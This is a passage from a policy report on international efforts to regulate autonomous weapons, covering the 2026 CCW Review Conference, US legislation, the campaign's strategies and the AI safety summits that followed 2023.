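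The government responded by reducing its dependence on any one company. The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI firms that repeatedly restrict government use, and calls for quickly bringing in several competing suppliers. Haydn Belfield had expected scarce expertise to give the AI community leverage. But when one of the few companies with a leading model refused to allow certain uses of it in 2026, the Pentagon had an alternative the same day. It would have been far harder to replace all the leading companies if they had refused together, but they were competing for the same contracts.

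### Congress takes up the directive

The dispute had more effect on legislators than on the Pentagon. On 8 June 2026, three days after Trump ordered the rewrite, the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced a bill on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee agreed to include most of it in the annual defence bill, which the committee finished on 10 June. Liang attributes the burst of proposals to growing unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy.

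The bill would turn much of the directive into law, including the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review. It is also more specific than the Pentagon has been about what that phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid the use of AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would make the American half of the Lima statement binding in US law. It would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to do.

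The provision on records serves the same purpose as the traceability clause that, according to Human Rights Watch, the United States helped to remove in Geneva that September. A bipartisan majority of a US committee was thus willing to impose on the country's own armed forces something that US diplomats would not accept in a voluntary international text.

The bill leaves the Pentagon free to have autonomous weapons. The committee wanted the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a command for it. The Pentagon's budget request also proposed a two-thirds cut to the office that would check whether the weapons work. The House version of the defence bill is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would pass Congress.

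### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of voluntary rules argue that the military powers will accept nothing else, and that modest rules those powers follow do more good than strict ones they ignore. National policy can also grow into law. In 1995 the Pentagon issued a new policy on blinding lasers, and within six weeks it had supplied the central definition of a treaty. But that policy contained a prohibition, whereas Directive 3000.09 sets out a procedure. A treaty copied from the directive would oblige governments to test and review their weapons without ruling any out. It could still prevent accidents, and it would be closer to the parts of the expert group's draft that cover testing and limits than to the draft's prohibitions.

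The events of 2026 weaken the claim that major powers will at least accept voluntary rules. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña text, which had no enforceable requirements, and American and Russian diplomats cut down even a non-binding document in Geneva. The directive lasted 14 years partly because it suited the Pentagon, and a president then ordered a new one by memorandum.

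Campaigners worry that declarations relieve the pressure for a treaty by letting governments appear to act. The United States proposed a code of conduct in December 2021 as an alternative to binding rules, and it issued its declaration in the same month as the General Assembly's first committee vote on autonomous weapons. Turkey endorsed the A Coruña text and seven months later told the CCW that the expert group's elements should not lead to a binding instrument. But Turkey already had little enthusiasm for a treaty, so its endorsement may reflect that position without having caused it.

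The voluntary texts do not seem to have weakened support for a treaty among governments that already wanted one. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama all endorsed the A Coruña document and still helped to propose a negotiating mandate in October 2026. If voluntary rules have weakened the demand for binding law, it would have been among undecided governments, but none of their officials has publicly given a summit declaration as the reason for staying out.

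## The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee to ask the CCW to start negotiations. The CCW's 128 parties responded at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. It ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The parties agreed to spend two more years working on an "instrument" and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

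Delegates did much of the bargaining in closed meetings, so accounts of it depend largely on what they told reporters afterwards. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome, but other published accounts agree with Løvold's on the main points.

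### The competing mandates

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a mandate calling for twenty-five days of talks and a draft protocol, all in 2027. It listed no prohibitions; negotiators would have worked those out from the elements the expert group had adopted in September.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a slower version. Løvold reports that it provided for fifteen days of negotiation in 2027 and fifteen in 2028, when the draft protocol would be due. This would have given negotiators five more days in total and an extra year. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline and warned that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

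Other governments questioned whether there should be a protocol at all. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises their positions from reports by Politico and NPR. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Both had declared the expert group's draft ready for negotiation in 2025, but evidently did not mean that the result had to be a treaty. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were resisting binding rules.

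The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, which would have postponed any decision until around the next Review Conference, in 2031.

Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one, a weaker commitment. If all 98 were CCW parties, they made up about three-quarters of the membership.

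### The dispute over observers

Before the conference could formally discuss any mandate, it had to adopt an agenda, and Russia refused to accept one because of a dispute with the European Union. All 27 EU members are parties to the CCW. The EU itself is only an observer, a status it has held since 1995, and its delegates have lately often used their speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine.

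The dispute had already stopped two smaller meetings the week before, on 12 and 13 November, when the parties to the CCW's protocols on explosive remnants of war and on mines could not adopt the agendas for their annual reviews. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) sets out Russia's conditions. Observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole segment would stop.

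Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany argued that it would give one delegation powers that belong to the conference president. Britain said that moving observers to the end of the day implied they had "nothing to add". The United States and Panama also objected, so Washington and Moscow disagreed on procedure, although both opposed a treaty.

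Some delegations sympathized with the complaint behind the conditions. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that many delegations see the EU as "hypocritical" because it speaks strongly about Ukraine and says relatively little about Gaza. But Russia's conditions would have applied to every observer, including the ICRC and the campaign groups.

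Weekend talks produced no compromise, and on Monday Russia blocked the agenda, according to Arete News's *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates decided to continue informally. According to Rauf, the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, and so lost its mandate to review the convention as a whole. Politico reported that Russia also kept observers out. If so, the informal arrangement let the discussion continue but gave Russia more than it had asked for, since its own conditions would have let observers speak at the end of each day.

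Disputes like this had already been shortening the CCW's meetings. Russia held up the rules of procedure at the 2024 annual meeting. The 2025 meeting used a shortened format with no general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Many international bodies would settle such a question by a vote. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus in the CCW has gone "from an aspiration to a requirement", which gives great leverage to any government willing to withhold its agreement.

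### How the mandate lost its wording

By Tuesday delegates were speaking about the mandate. Pakistan told the conference that it faced one decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". On Wednesday the ICRC, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. The text then changed as follows, by Løvold's account:

| When | Wording under discussion |
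|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | All operative parts in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate" |
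| Friday night | First a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday evening all the important parts of the text were still in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they have not agreed on. They were also arguing over what a protocol would do. Under one heavily qualified sentence, it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". American and Russian diplomats had won the same argument over the September elements, cutting most of what went beyond existing law.

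Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Euronews reported that Russia was still holding up the talks on that last scheduled afternoon (*Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms*, 2026).

During the night the states that wanted a treaty dropped most of their remaining demands in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. They gave up the phrase "presumption of a protocol", which would have made binding law the expected result and left opponents to argue for something weaker. Without it, the text set no expected outcome. A mixture of binding and non-binding parts, which closely resembled France's proposal, was also dropped. Under the two o'clock text, states still had to negotiate and to include prohibitions and restrictions, but they did not have to produce a treaty.

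Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", although the second phrase is nearly identical to the opening of the CCW's full title, "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected a tactic, since a diplomat who claims to have no flexibility can leave those who want a deal to make the concessions. They had no way to check in the middle of the night, and by 3:30 a.m. both terms had been removed.

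Russia therefore made the final cuts, but other governments had helped remove "protocol" before then. The United States wanted voluntary guidelines, and even France and Germany had not insisted on a wholly binding text. Jurist blames American and Russian opposition together, while Politico focuses on Russia. Nobody outside the room can tell whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text, because the Americans never had to choose once Russia objected.

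A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The expert group had finished its three-year task in September, so rejecting the new mandate would have left the CCW with none on autonomous weapons. The seven sponsors accepted the kind of mandate that Stop Killer Robots had told states to reject a few weeks earlier. Austria had faced the same choice in December 2021.

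### What the parties decided

The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 and report in 2028. Jurist reports that the group will draft provisions and recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The group works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol. If the group did recommend a protocol, the parties would still have to adopt it.

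The new task is somewhat more specific than the last one. The previous mandate, which Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* summarises, called only for elements of an instrument, whereas the group now has to produce the instrument itself. In December 2021 the United States worried that the word "instrument" by itself implied a treaty. It has since accepted the word in two mandates, which is a small change in what it will agree to discuss.

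The loss of "negotiate" may matter less than the struggle over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted that convention in 2024. Diplomats can write a treaty under that verb if they have agreed to write one. The damage in Geneva came from the loss of "protocol", which would have settled that they were writing a treaty.

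Washington and Moscow got the veto that Løvold had expected them to seek. But the mandate does not confine the group to voluntary measures, and it sets a date three years earlier than the American proposal would have. Løvold nonetheless concluded that the two governments got what they wanted. That is fair if they aimed to keep the power to stop a treaty, but the United States had also wanted to rule one out and failed to do so.

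### Reactions

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Her superior, Guterres, had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of the year. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, spoke of a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Their roles gave both an interest in the outcome. The change from "elements" to an instrument and the new date best support their claim.

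The ICRC disagreed, saying it "regrets" the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Before the talks, it had asked for such rules within a year, with support from Guterres and Pope Leo XIV, according to NPR.

Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay puts civilians at risk while armies are already using the technology. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", and Max Tegmark of FLI called it "an empty agreement". Brazil had helped propose the seven-state mandate and then accepted much less. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy and that "diplomats are very slow".

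On the final night, the wording changed at least five times in about twelve hours, so slowness explains little about what happened. The treaty's supporters could write a mandate quickly but could not make Russia accept it.

Russia again argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and it cited a 2024 working paper in which it had said that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia could have argued for that balance while negotiating what an instrument should contain, so the argument does not explain why it would not let negotiations begin. The United States argued for voluntary norms. When Løvold asked about Schialer's draft in October, a State Department spokesman declined to comment on ongoing negotiations, and Russia's mission in Geneva did not reply.

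### Staying, voting or leaving

Governments that want a treaty could work in the expert group until 2028. Nearly all the major military powers take part, and the group can build on its September elements. Supporters could also use the sessions to write a fuller text than Russia will accept and then take it to another forum. However, a change of policy in Washington may come too late to help, because the next American president takes office in January 2029, after the group is due to report.

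The CCW also has its own majority procedure. In August Stop Killer Robots pointed out that if the conference could not agree on a mandate, states could formally propose a new protocol. Under Article 8 of the convention, if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must call a conference on the proposal and invite all states. The CCW has 128 parties, so a majority is 65, and by September, 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text. The difficulty would come at that conference, which would reopen the old argument over whether a new protocol needs consensus. The majority would probably have to vote on the rules of procedure first, and the outvoted states might walk out.

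The General Assembly could give a mandate without these difficulties, since it decides by majority. But the October resolution only asked the CCW to start negotiations, which the parties have now declined to do, so supporters would need a new resolution. The First Committee will next take up disarmament resolutions in autumn 2027. By then the expert group will be partway through its work, and governments that disliked the 2025 New York consultations could argue that the Assembly should wait for the group's report. Supporters will also no longer have Guterres's backing as Secretary-General, since he leaves office at the end of 2026.

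Some people think it is already time for a standalone treaty. Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to seek rules outside the CCW. Before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Rauf is more cautious, and thinks that whether such a process begins depends on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028 and on whether the treaty's supporters are willing to move to another forum.

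Supporters of a treaty need not wait until 2028 to start talks outside the CCW. Talks on cluster munitions continued in the CCW while Norway's process produced a treaty outside it, and governments took part in both. Canada and Norway both began with far fewer supporters than the 98 states counted in Geneva, so there would be enough to start talks even if many of those states dropped out. A standalone process still needs a government to offer to host it. Herlofson leads a Red Cross society and cannot make that offer for Norway. Austria, Brazil and their partners could, but on the last night in Geneva they chose to weaken their own proposal to keep the CCW talks going.

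## What moved states across these cases, and what did not

Campaigners chose a different mix of demand, partners and forum in almost every case. The table lists those choices beside the governments they reached. Its last column uses the scale from the start of the report, which runs from what a government says to what it builds and uses.

| Case | Choice | States reached | How they moved |
|---|---|---|---|
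| Blinding lasers, 1986–1995 | A narrow rule on one injury, inside the CCW | The United States, then the other CCW parties | The United States dropped its opposition, accepted a protocol and cancelled a weapon |
| Landmines, 1996–1997 | A full ban, outside the CCW, with two-thirds voting | About 50 supporters, then more than 120 signatories | Signed a treaty and destroyed stockpiles; five left in 2025–2026 |
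| Cluster munitions, 2006–2008 | A ban with one exemption, outside the CCW | 25 supporters, then 110 members by 2021 | Joined a treaty; Lithuania has since left |
| Autonomous weapons in Geneva, 2013–2021 | A total ban, under the consensus rule | About 30 governments, nearly all in the Non-Aligned Movement | Called for a ban; no objector accepted a negotiating mandate |
| Letters, film and polls, 2015–2026 | Warnings from scientists and appeals to the public | No government with a traceable link | No known change |
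| Two-tier approach, 2019–2026 | Human control over all autonomous weapons, a ban on some | 68 states in 2021, 130 in 2026 | Backed a binding instrument |
| Regional conferences and the General Assembly, 2023–2026 | Forums without a veto | Mostly small states; 156 to 164 yes votes in committee | Voted yes; the United States and Israel switched to no |
| Voluntary texts, 2023–2026 | Principles with no legal force | 58 states for the American declaration, 45 for A Coruña | Endorsed principles; by 2026 the United States and China no longer did |
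| Company limits, 2018–2026 | Refusal to supply | The United States | The Pentagon changed suppliers; a Senate committee wrote limits into a bill |
| Review Conference, November 2026 | Supporters gave up "protocol" and "negotiate" | All CCW parties | Agreed to "elaborate" an instrument of undecided legal force |

Blinding lasers are the only case in which the leading opponent of a binding rule came to accept it.

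### Rosert and Sauer's comparison

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer judged the campaign's strategy suboptimal in 2020. They used research into how international norms arise to list what successful campaigns do. The list includes finding a simple and emotional description of the harm, recruiting influential organisations, shaming governments, and deciding whether to use a forum, reform it or leave it. Rosert and Sauer then checked which of these things campaigners had done about blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons. They picked lasers and landmines because both campaigns had won, against very different weapons and in different forums.

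They found that opponents of autonomous weapons had done about as well as their predecessors at raising awareness, supplying expertise and building a coalition. The opponents' difficulties came from how they described the problem and which forum they chose. Autonomy causes no characteristic wound that people can recognise, as they can blindness or lost limbs. The phrase "killer robots" got attention but also made existing technology sound like science fiction, which helped governments that wanted to call the talks premature.

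Rosert and Sauer acknowledged that their method could not rank these components or show which combination is enough to succeed. They compared two winning campaigns with an unfinished one, and no failed ones. Losing campaigns may have done many of the same things, so the comparison is better evidence of what autonomous weapons campaigners lacked than of whether they needed it.

#### Arguing from dignity

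Campaigners only partly followed the advice to lead with human dignity. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC now talk about a moral line, and the campaign wants a ban on weapons that target people. But Human Rights Watch and others kept arguing from the law of war as well.

Poll respondents who opposed the weapons most often gave moral reasons, as Rosert and Sauer would have expected. These reasons had little effect on the text in Geneva, where American and Russian diplomats removed even a mention of "ethical considerations". The expert group worked within the law of war, so delegates could always rule ethics out of scope. The removal suggests that the dignity argument did not persuade the objecting states. Appeals to protect civilians and prevent an arms race did not persuade them either, so the failure of the dignity argument is no reason to think a different one would have worked.

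#### Requiring human control

The second recommendation was to write a duty of human control into law instead of banning a category of weapon. Campaigners and most supportive governments did this, though Rosert and Sauer noted that the campaign had started before the article appeared.

The best evidence that the new demand helped comes from European governments that had never joined the call for a ban. Belgium and Norway, for example, were not seeking new law in 2019 but supported a negotiating mandate in 2026. The regional conferences and the war in Ukraine fell in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the demand. The demand also gave objectors more wording to weaken.

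#### Voting in the CCW

Nobody tried the third recommendation, which was to press for majority voting in the CCW. No government is known to have called for a vote on the mandate in 2021 or 2026. It is therefore as uncertain as it was in 2020 whether a vote would have produced a protocol or driven out the military powers.

On both occasions, though, governments that wanted a treaty accepted a text they thought inadequate. They had a legal argument for voting, but probably didn't use it because they expected a quarrel with Washington and Moscow, and a protocol without the states that matter most. The same governments vote every year in New York because a resolution carries neither risk.

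#### When to leave

Rosert and Sauer also advised against leaving the CCW, because support was too thin. They cited an estimate by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink that a norm starts to spread quickly once about a third of states, including influential ones, have adopted it. In 2020 only 30 states wanted a ban, no state had taken the lead, and developing and Western countries had not formed a coalition.

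Two of these gaps have closed. Support for a binding instrument grew from 68 states in December 2021, already about a third of the UN's members, to 130 in 2026, about two-thirds. The seven sponsors of the October mandate include Austria and Belgium as well as Brazil and Mexico. Yet the objectors have not joined them. Either influential governments matter much more than the number of supporters, or declaring support for a treaty takes too little commitment to count as adopting a norm. Rosert and Sauer's main unmet condition is a host government. When Norway took on that role for cluster munitions, it began with only 25 supporters.

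### Which coalitions had an effect

Campaign groups and the ICRC have the strongest claim to have changed something, namely the diplomatic agenda. Rosert and Sauer report that almost all governments agree the campaign is the reason the UN's arms control talks took up autonomous weapons. States, particularly developing ones, also routinely credit it with influencing the Geneva talks. Such acknowledgement by officials is better evidence of influence than a rising count. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch played a similar part on lasers and landmines, so this finding does not depend on one campaign.

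Campaigners have less money to work with. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic interviewed fourteen of them for its 2026 guide, which cites an estimate that funding for humanitarian organisations worldwide fell by more than 30% between 2024 and 2025. Stricter visa rules also keep campaigners and survivors away from meetings in New York. The clinic recommends spending less effort on diplomats and more on officials in capitals, who decide national policy. The November conference supports that advice, because if Russia's delegates really had no authority to accept the word "negotiate", nobody in Geneva could have persuaded them to accept it.

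Small states acting through regional meetings supplied votes and a shared position. The clinic credits communiqués agreed in Maputo in 2017 and Santiago in 2018 with helping to win support for a 2022 declaration on the use of explosive weapons in towns, though that declaration was voluntary. On autonomous weapons, the regional meetings enlarged the majority but did not win over any government whose consent the CCW lacked.

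Scientists have received no official acknowledgement comparable to the campaign's. Their clearest successes were with two employers, KAIST and Google, but the armed forces could find other suppliers.

Autonomous weapons diplomacy has lacked two kinds of champion: a government to host negotiations, as Canada and Norway did, and a military power willing to give up the weapon, as the United States was in 1995. In World Politics Review, Carpenter cited work by the political scientist Naomi Egel suggesting that a middle-sized country might volunteer because leading a humanitarian treaty brings influence and a good reputation. Carpenter thought New Zealand, Austria or Germany might do it.

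Germany and France show that a state's public stance can be a poor guide to how it will negotiate. German coalition agreements called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013 and again in 2018, and President Macron told *Wired* in 2018 that he was "dead against" them. On 22 October 2026 both countries were among fifty states asking for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which cites a Guardian report. Within a month, in Geneva, neither was insisting on a binding protocol. Both had changed what they said and which texts they endorsed, but they could still accept an outcome that was not legally binding.

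### Military value, rivalry and changes of government

#### Military value

Perhaps the objectors want the weapons. Sauer explains why armies value autonomy more than anything earlier campaigns tried to ban. A weapon that needs no radio link can keep working when radio is jammed, and it is harder to detect because it doesn't have to transmit. One person can direct dozens or hundreds of weapons at once. Most importantly, a weapon that picks its own target reacts faster than one that waits for a distant operator. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon by comparison, and armies could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other arms.

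This explanation fits all the weapons treaties in the table. The most convincing evidence is the five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty had not changed, but those governments had come to think they might need mines.

The value of autonomous weapons to a state explains less about the differences among advanced military powers. France and Germany have large arms industries but were still willing to call the draft rules ready for negotiation. Value also cannot explain why the United States voted for a resolution in 2023 and against one in 2025, since autonomous weapons did not become vital to it in those two years.

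#### Rivalry

Fear of helping an enemy, which Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* blames for the lack of agreement, gives even a government that wants a limit a reason to resist one. BTW Media reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit had signed its non-binding declaration by the close. More signed later, but fear of a rival seems able to discourage governments from making even a non-binding promise.

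Worsening relations since 2022 cannot be the main cause of the deadlock. In 2018, Russia, the United States, Israel and South Korea had already refused to negotiate a treaty, and Sauer described an "arms control winter" in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Rivals can also agree on limits. Rosert and Sauer mention that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to refrain from dangerous military activities, including the use of blinding lasers, six years before the protocol. Part of the difference from autonomous weapons may be that breaking that promise would leave an injured pilot as evidence. Autonomy is much harder to detect, so neither Washington nor Moscow could be confident that the other was keeping a promise about it.

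#### Changes of government

Elections are a good explanation for why states change their votes. President Trump promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in his 2025 National Security Strategy, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Defense Secretary Hegseth followed in January 2026 with a memo on adopting military AI faster.

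The change went beyond autonomous weapons. In late 2025 the First Committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States opposed it. A year earlier President Biden had agreed with Xi Jinping that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution was broader than that agreement, and the 44 abstentions suggest that many other governments were also uneasy about it.

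Elections have not changed the American position on a treaty. The United States refused binding negotiations under Trump in 2018, under Biden in 2021 and under Trump again in 2026. Biden's officials were friendlier to UN resolutions and summits, but a campaign would have been wrong to read their votes in New York as progress towards a treaty.

### Did battlefield use change anything?

Campaigners long lacked victims to point to, but reports that the weapons were in use do not seem to have moved most governments. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made loitering munitions had pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before, though it did not establish that any had killed someone without an operator's involvement. Fortune (2021) mentions reports of similar munitions in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia and of autonomous guns used by Israel against Hamas. These reports were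 public before the Sixth Review Conference that December, yet Bruun found that most governments' views on regulation had not changed during the year.

The 2024 swarm attack near Bakhmut could not have influenced the talks at the time, because press accounts of its autonomous targeting appeared only in 2026. The Zaporizhzhia strike is a better test of whether such attacks move states, because the victims were civilians and the news broke a week before the expert group's last session.

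#### The evidence from Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the attack, published on 24 August. Ukrainian specialists concluded that the drones were autonomous because they carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six gave off no radio signals. The drones contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. One computer was unencrypted, so the specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and code showing which targets it had learned to recognise.

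This is strong evidence that no one was steering the drones as they struck. But it comes from one side in the war, and the Times did not publish pictures of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

It is less clear that a machine chose whom or what to attack. As the investigators understand it, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the drone picks something there to attack, such as propane tanks. A government that wanted to keep such weapons could argue that they fall outside the expert group's definition, because personnel had picked out the target by choosing the station.

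#### What governments did afterwards

No government is known to have changed its position because of the deaths. Diplomats met in Geneva a week after the report, and the United States and Russia weakened the draft at the end of that session. Stop Killer Robots had already counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate in August, so at most a few of the 76 listed in September could have joined in response. The share of yes votes in the First Committee was the same in October 2026 as a year earlier, and Russia and the United States still opposed a treaty mandate in November.

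Castellanos-Jankiewicz used the deaths near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia to argue for a treaty three days before that conference. Four months is a short time for a government to change policy, so later effects are possible.

Landmine campaigners had field hospital data on large numbers of mine victims. In Ukraine, the three deaths were among more than 55,000 civilian casualties since 2022, and only an examination of the wreckage could show that autonomy was involved. Rosert and Sauer had anticipated this problem. A higher death count would help campaigners only if investigators could keep establishing which deaths involved autonomy.

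Use in battle can also push governments the other way. Ukraine is testing AI that selects its own targets in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. An army whose drones lose their radio links to jamming can see from the war what autonomy can do. Michael Horowitz's earlier survey experiments found a similar reaction among Americans.

### Norms made by armies

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) that law will always lag behind autonomous weapons. They recommended studying the norms that emerge as armed forces develop and operate the weapons. These norms are shared ideas of what is acceptable, and they can form without a treaty. Armies that have used a weapon for years come to regard a certain amount of human involvement as normal, and diplomats then find it hard to demand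 more.

Several features of the Geneva talks fit this argument. Early on, some governments tried to exempt the air defences they already had. The word "judgment" in the expert group's text came from the Pentagon's directive. The chair distinguished between a class of targets and a group of targets that personnel have picked out, which closely resembles the directive's test for "semi-autonomous" weapons. The laser protocol also took its definition from a Pentagon policy.

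These examples show national rules shaping international ones, which is somewhat different from soldiers' habits shaping them. Landmines fit Bode and Huelss's argument less well. Armies had treated them as ordinary for most of a century, yet a campaign made them disreputable in a few years. Practice gives existing uses an advantage, but campaigners can overcome it when armies can do without the weapon.

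If Bode and Huelss are right, the most important decisions are being made in Ukraine. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, calls the war a "grim laboratory" where soldiers, programmers and companies set the pace. So far both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator has already chosen. By 2028, when the expert group is due to report, many armies may consider this use normal. A rule against it would then be much harder to get than a rule against weapons that search a city for targets on their own.

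### If a ban is the wrong goal

Some scholars don't see the lack of a ban as a failure. Sauer, who disagrees, summarizes the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that machines feel no fear or anger, don't take revenge, and can wait before returning fire because they need not protect themselves. Arkin also argues that they might in time distinguish civilians from soldiers better than people do, and that an early ban would give up that benefit.

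Arkin's prediction is about future machines, so the strike in Zaporizhzhia does not refute it. But there is little sign that armies adopt autonomy for the reasons he gives. Sauer thinks their main motive is speed, and a weapon built to fire first will not use its ability to wait.

Robert Trager's alternative to a ban, stopping the weapons from spreading, has a more practical problem. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone's minicomputer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. If a sanctioned government at war can get the parts, export controls alone will probably not keep them from other governments.

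Other critics of a ban prefer testing standards and voluntary rules. Military powers accepted more of these measures than of the campaign's proposals, but by 2026 they were rejecting moderate requests as well.

### Lessons with one example behind them

Campaigners sometimes cite blinding lasers as evidence that a major power can be won over, but this is the only such case. A rival's laser probably helped to change the American position in 1995, while a rival's autonomous drones did not have that effect in 2026. This suggests that fear of a rival's weapon leads to a ban only when a government does not much want the weapon for its own use.

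The expert group's 2023 mandate is another single example. Russia may have accepted it partly to keep the talks out of New York. The same kind of pressure failed in 2026, since a resolution explicitly asking for negotiations did not lead to them.

Evidence that a treaty restrains governments that refuse to join also comes mainly from the landmine treaty, and the war in Ukraine has weakened that evidence. An autonomous weapons treaty without the military powers would cover a weapon they value more than landmines, and breaches would be harder to detect.

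## Advocacy about frontier AI risk since 2023

FLI, which had organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, published an open letter on frontier AI in March 2023. It asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, who had signed both letters on weapons. No laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) said that Silicon Valley did not heed the letter.

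Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The statement contained no policy proposal or call to stop any work, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it. The founders' letter of 2017 had attracted executives' signatures in much the same way.

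Britain responded most visibly. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak commented on the statement within a day or so, and on 7 June 2023 he announced an international summit on AI safety. But he had met the heads of the same three companies the week before the statement, so their access to him may explain the summit just as well as the statement does. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They also backed a scientific report on the risks, and Britain set up an institute to test models. Governments had changed what they said and created some expertise, but none had accepted a limit.

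### Summits after Bletchley

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies pledged to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, turned away from safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations working on security threats presented their work in hotels around the city, while delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk could be dismissed as science fiction. Campaigners against blinding lasers and autonomous weapons had also had their concerns dismissed as science fiction.

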